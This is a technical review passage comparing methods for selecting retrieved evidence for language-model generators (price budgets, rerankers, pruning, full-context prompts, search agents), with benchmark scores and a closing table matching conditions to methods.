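Some evidence, such as articles behind a paywall, costs money to read. In *When Knowledge Is Not Free*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave web passages access prices of 0, 1 or 4 units, based on a language model's judgment of how hard each website was to access. They drew prices at random for the less common sites, which supply about 27% of the passages. For two sets of medical questions, they also added medical textbooks to the 4-unit group.

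They compared five selection rules at budgets from 0 to 30 units:

- take the most relevant passages that fit the budget
- take the passages with the most relevance per unit of price
- find the set with the highest total relevance
- find the set with the highest total relevance after a penalty for similar passages
- use maximal marginal relevance with a penalty for price

No rule was best across datasets, budgets and generators. With Qwen3-8B, relevance per unit of budget used did best on HotpotQA and NQ, while the highest total relevance did best on TriviaQA. With Llama 3.1 8B, relevance alone did best on HotpotQA and TriviaQA. Larger budgets did not reliably improve answers. For each generator, F1 fell at least once as the budget grew in all 25 combinations of rule and dataset. F1 peaked at the largest budget in only six combinations for Qwen and four for Llama. If the budget made no difference,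 about 3.6 of the 25 would peak there by chance.

Each test used only 100 questions, and the confidence intervals extend about nine points either way, so the order of the rules could be mostly noise. The generator could also fill unused slots with free passages, so a larger budget mainly changed which sources it read rather than how much it read. All five rules score a passage by its similarity to the question, so the experiment doesn't show whether a system that estimated utility would spend the money better.

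Wu and colleagues also let the generator buy one passage at a time, choose the price level and stop when it had enough. With a limit of 20 units, Qwen3-8B spent an average of 0.5 units per NQ question and reached an F1 of 49.9, compared with 45.2 for the best fixed rule. On HotpotQA it reached only 30.3, compared with 40.9 for the best fixed rule, possibly because it could search only with the original question. Llama spent 13.5 units on NQ for an F1 of 46.8. When the limit on MedQA rose from 20 to 30, Llama's spending rose from 18.4 to 27.0 and its F1 fell from 60 to 56. Buying one passage at a time can therefore greatly reduce spending, but only if the model stops once it has enough passages. The access prices don't include the model calls needed to make these decisions.

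### How much room is left for a selector

Before adding a selection step, a developer can measure the most it could improve the output. Li and Ouyang did this by giving generators no evidence, all the available sentences, or only the gold sentences. The table gives token F1 on 500 HotpotQA questions and 452 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations about encyclopedia topics.

| Generator | HotpotQA, none | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, gold only | Dialogue, none | Dialogue, all | Dialogue, gold only |
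|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.437 | 0.780 | 0.828 | 0.200 | 0.251 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.298 | 0.545 | 0.671 | 0.216 | 0.248 | 0.278 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.260 | 0.151 | 0.627 | 0.203 | 0.233 | 0.268 |

The difference between the "all" and "gold only" scores shows how much a selector could improve results. On HotpotQA, perfect selection would add only 0.048 for GPT-4o mini but 0.476 for Mistral, which did better with no evidence than with all of it. In the dialogue task, the difference was small for all three generators. Many different replies are acceptable in that task, and sentences without a gold label can still be useful.

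Li and Ouyang imitated selectors of different quality by mixing gold sentences with distractors and varying the chance of including each kind separately. On HotpotQA, recall mattered far more than precision for GPT-4o mini, but not for Mistral. When recall was low, raising precision sometimes made GPT-4o mini's answers worse.

Even a perfect selector can do harm if its labels are incomplete. When Li and Ouyang removed the gold label from one sentence per HotpotQA question, GPT-4o mini did worse with only the remaining gold sentences than with the whole text. A selector trained on such labels would learn to discard evidence that the generator needs.

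The study probably understates the harm from distractors in a real system. Its distractors were random, whereas a real selector is more likely to keep those that resemble an answer. All three generators are small or old by late-2026 standards, and HotpotQA supplied only about 40 sentences per question, so the results don't show how a current model handles hundreds of pages.

### When everything fits in the window

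In some tests, stronger models did not need selection, at least when the right documents were already in the prompt. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* compared whole documents with selected passages on questions about research papers. Each question came with 11 papers, and the passages were the three paragraphs most similar to the question. The scores below are for the 38 questions that had an answer.

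| Generator | All 11 papers | Three paragraphs | Three paragraphs with titles, abstracts and section names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.605 | 0.500 | 0.553 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.671 | 0.500 | 0.539 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.697 | 0.474 | 0.566 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.592 | 0.513 | 0.474 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.658 | 0.487 | 0.539 |

All five models did best with the full papers. Selected paragraphs did worse partly because a paragraph out of context doesn't show which paper it comes from, and restoring the titles and headings helped four of the models. But the full papers beat the better selection by only two to five questions per model. The selection was also basic, with only three paragraphs and no reranker, and a good reranker might have closed the gap.

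Questions that need several facts are hard to answer from a short selection. For 50 questions about a collection of 609 news articles, the top ten chunks included at least one necessary fact 82% of the time but every necessary fact only 19% of the time. GPT-5 answered 60% of the questions correctly from these chunks and 86% from a much longer prompt of whole articles. However, the long prompt included the right articles by design, so the difference mostly reflects the search's failure to find them.

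A reranker can greatly reduce how much text the generator has to read. In another test, the researchers hid facts in a book-like text of a million characters and split it into 5,671 pieces. An embedding search had to return the top 920 pieces to include both facts for every two-step question, but after reranking, the top 149 were enough. For one-step questions, the number fell from 104 to one.

Longer prompts need not be more expensive if many questions use the same documents. The news prompts averaged about 63,000 tokens, compared with 2,560 for ten chunks. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, the long prompt costs 50 cents uncached but only 1.3 cents when read from the cache, while ten uncached chunks cost 2 cents. A company whose staff all consult the same manual could save money this way, but the news experiment could not have, because it used different articles for each question.

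More aggressive pruning can also hurt a recent small model. *UNICORN* (Byun, Poth and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on 100 questions built so that all the evidence was in the text. The model scored 0.89 with the full text and 0.80 with the best pruner, which removed about 75% of the text. The loss was larger when the evidence was scattered through the text (0.97 to 0.78). However, pruning raised the score on summaries from 0.35 to 0.45.

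### When the generator can search again

A search agent, a model that decides what to look up next, can recover from a poor first selection. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) gave agents BM25 search with no reranker. GPT-5.5 answered 83.1% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly, for about 35 cents each. Claude Opus 4.7, which searched about half as often, answered 69.8% correctly. In the cases the researchers examined, it tended to pursue a wrong lead for too long.

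These agents still select passages, but they do it themselves. Each search stores up to 1,000 results and shows the agent short excerpts from the first five. The agent can then browse further down the list or open a document. GPT-5.5's searches returned 94.7% of the evidence documents, but the agent saw excerpts from only 73.6% and opened or cited 58.9%. For GPT-5.4, the share of evidence seen in excerpts was no higher with 1,000 stored results than with 50, where it peaked.

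The order of the results still affects a strong agent's accuracy. When Hsu and colleagues adjusted BM25 for long documents, GPT-5.4's accuracy on 100 questions rose from 64% to 82%. They chose the settings using questions from the same benchmark, which may exaggerate the gain. Caching kept costs down, since 82% to 90% of the tokens in these tests came from the cache.

It is unclear how much a reranker would help agents this strong. The large gains on BrowseComp-Plus were for open models such as gpt-oss-20b. For that model, Meng and colleagues found that reranking also reduced the average number of searches from 31.0 to 27.6. Each avoided search saves a model call and the text the search would have added. However, pruning mistakes can accumulate. Byun and colleagues point out that an agent writes its next query after reading the selected text, so removing useful text can lead to a worse search.

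Stronger rerankers may benefit more than weaker ones from a better candidate pool. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a benchmark for finding papers that inspire new research, adding the missing relevant papers to the pool helped stronger rerankers more.

The strongest models in these tests, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than the best models of late 2026. The tests compare whole documents, relevance rankings and searches by agents. The evidence for scoring passages by their effect on the generator comes almost entirely from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, or about eight billion for information gain pruning. None of these experiments shows that such scoring improves a current top model's answers enough to justify the extra computation.

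### Which method suits which conditions

The table matches common conditions with the method that the evidence favours. Most of the evidence comes from questions with short factual answers.

| Condition | Method | Evidence and limits |
|---|---|---|
| One slot | A cross-encoder, with the slot left empty if the generator is already confident | Both parts helped separately after a weak search, but the combination is untested |
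| Many slots, few extra candidates | The original search order | Reordering five BM25 passages for five slots changed average F1 by at most 0.004 |
| Many more candidates than slots | A small cross-encoder | Large gains for open search agents, smaller ones when the first search is good |
| Redundant pool | Removal of near copies, then a score that rewards new content | Better than filling by relevance on HotpotQA, but similar wording can hide different facts |
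| Multi-hop question | A selector that reads the candidates together | Qwen3-32B did much better on 2WikiQA this way than after judging passages singly |
| Answer known from memory | A confidence check before retrieval | Helped on TriviaQA, but hardly at all when the passages were good |
| No access to token probabilities | A cross-encoder or a list-wise prompt | Neither needs the generator's probabilities; comparing sampled answers is possible but needs many more calls |
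| Sources with different prices | Buying one passage at a time | Cheap with Qwen3-8B, wasteful with Llama 3.1 8B, and poor on multi-hop questions |
| All documents fit in the window | The whole text for a strong generator, with caching if many questions share it | Five strong models did better with full papers, but on only 38 questions and against a basic selector |
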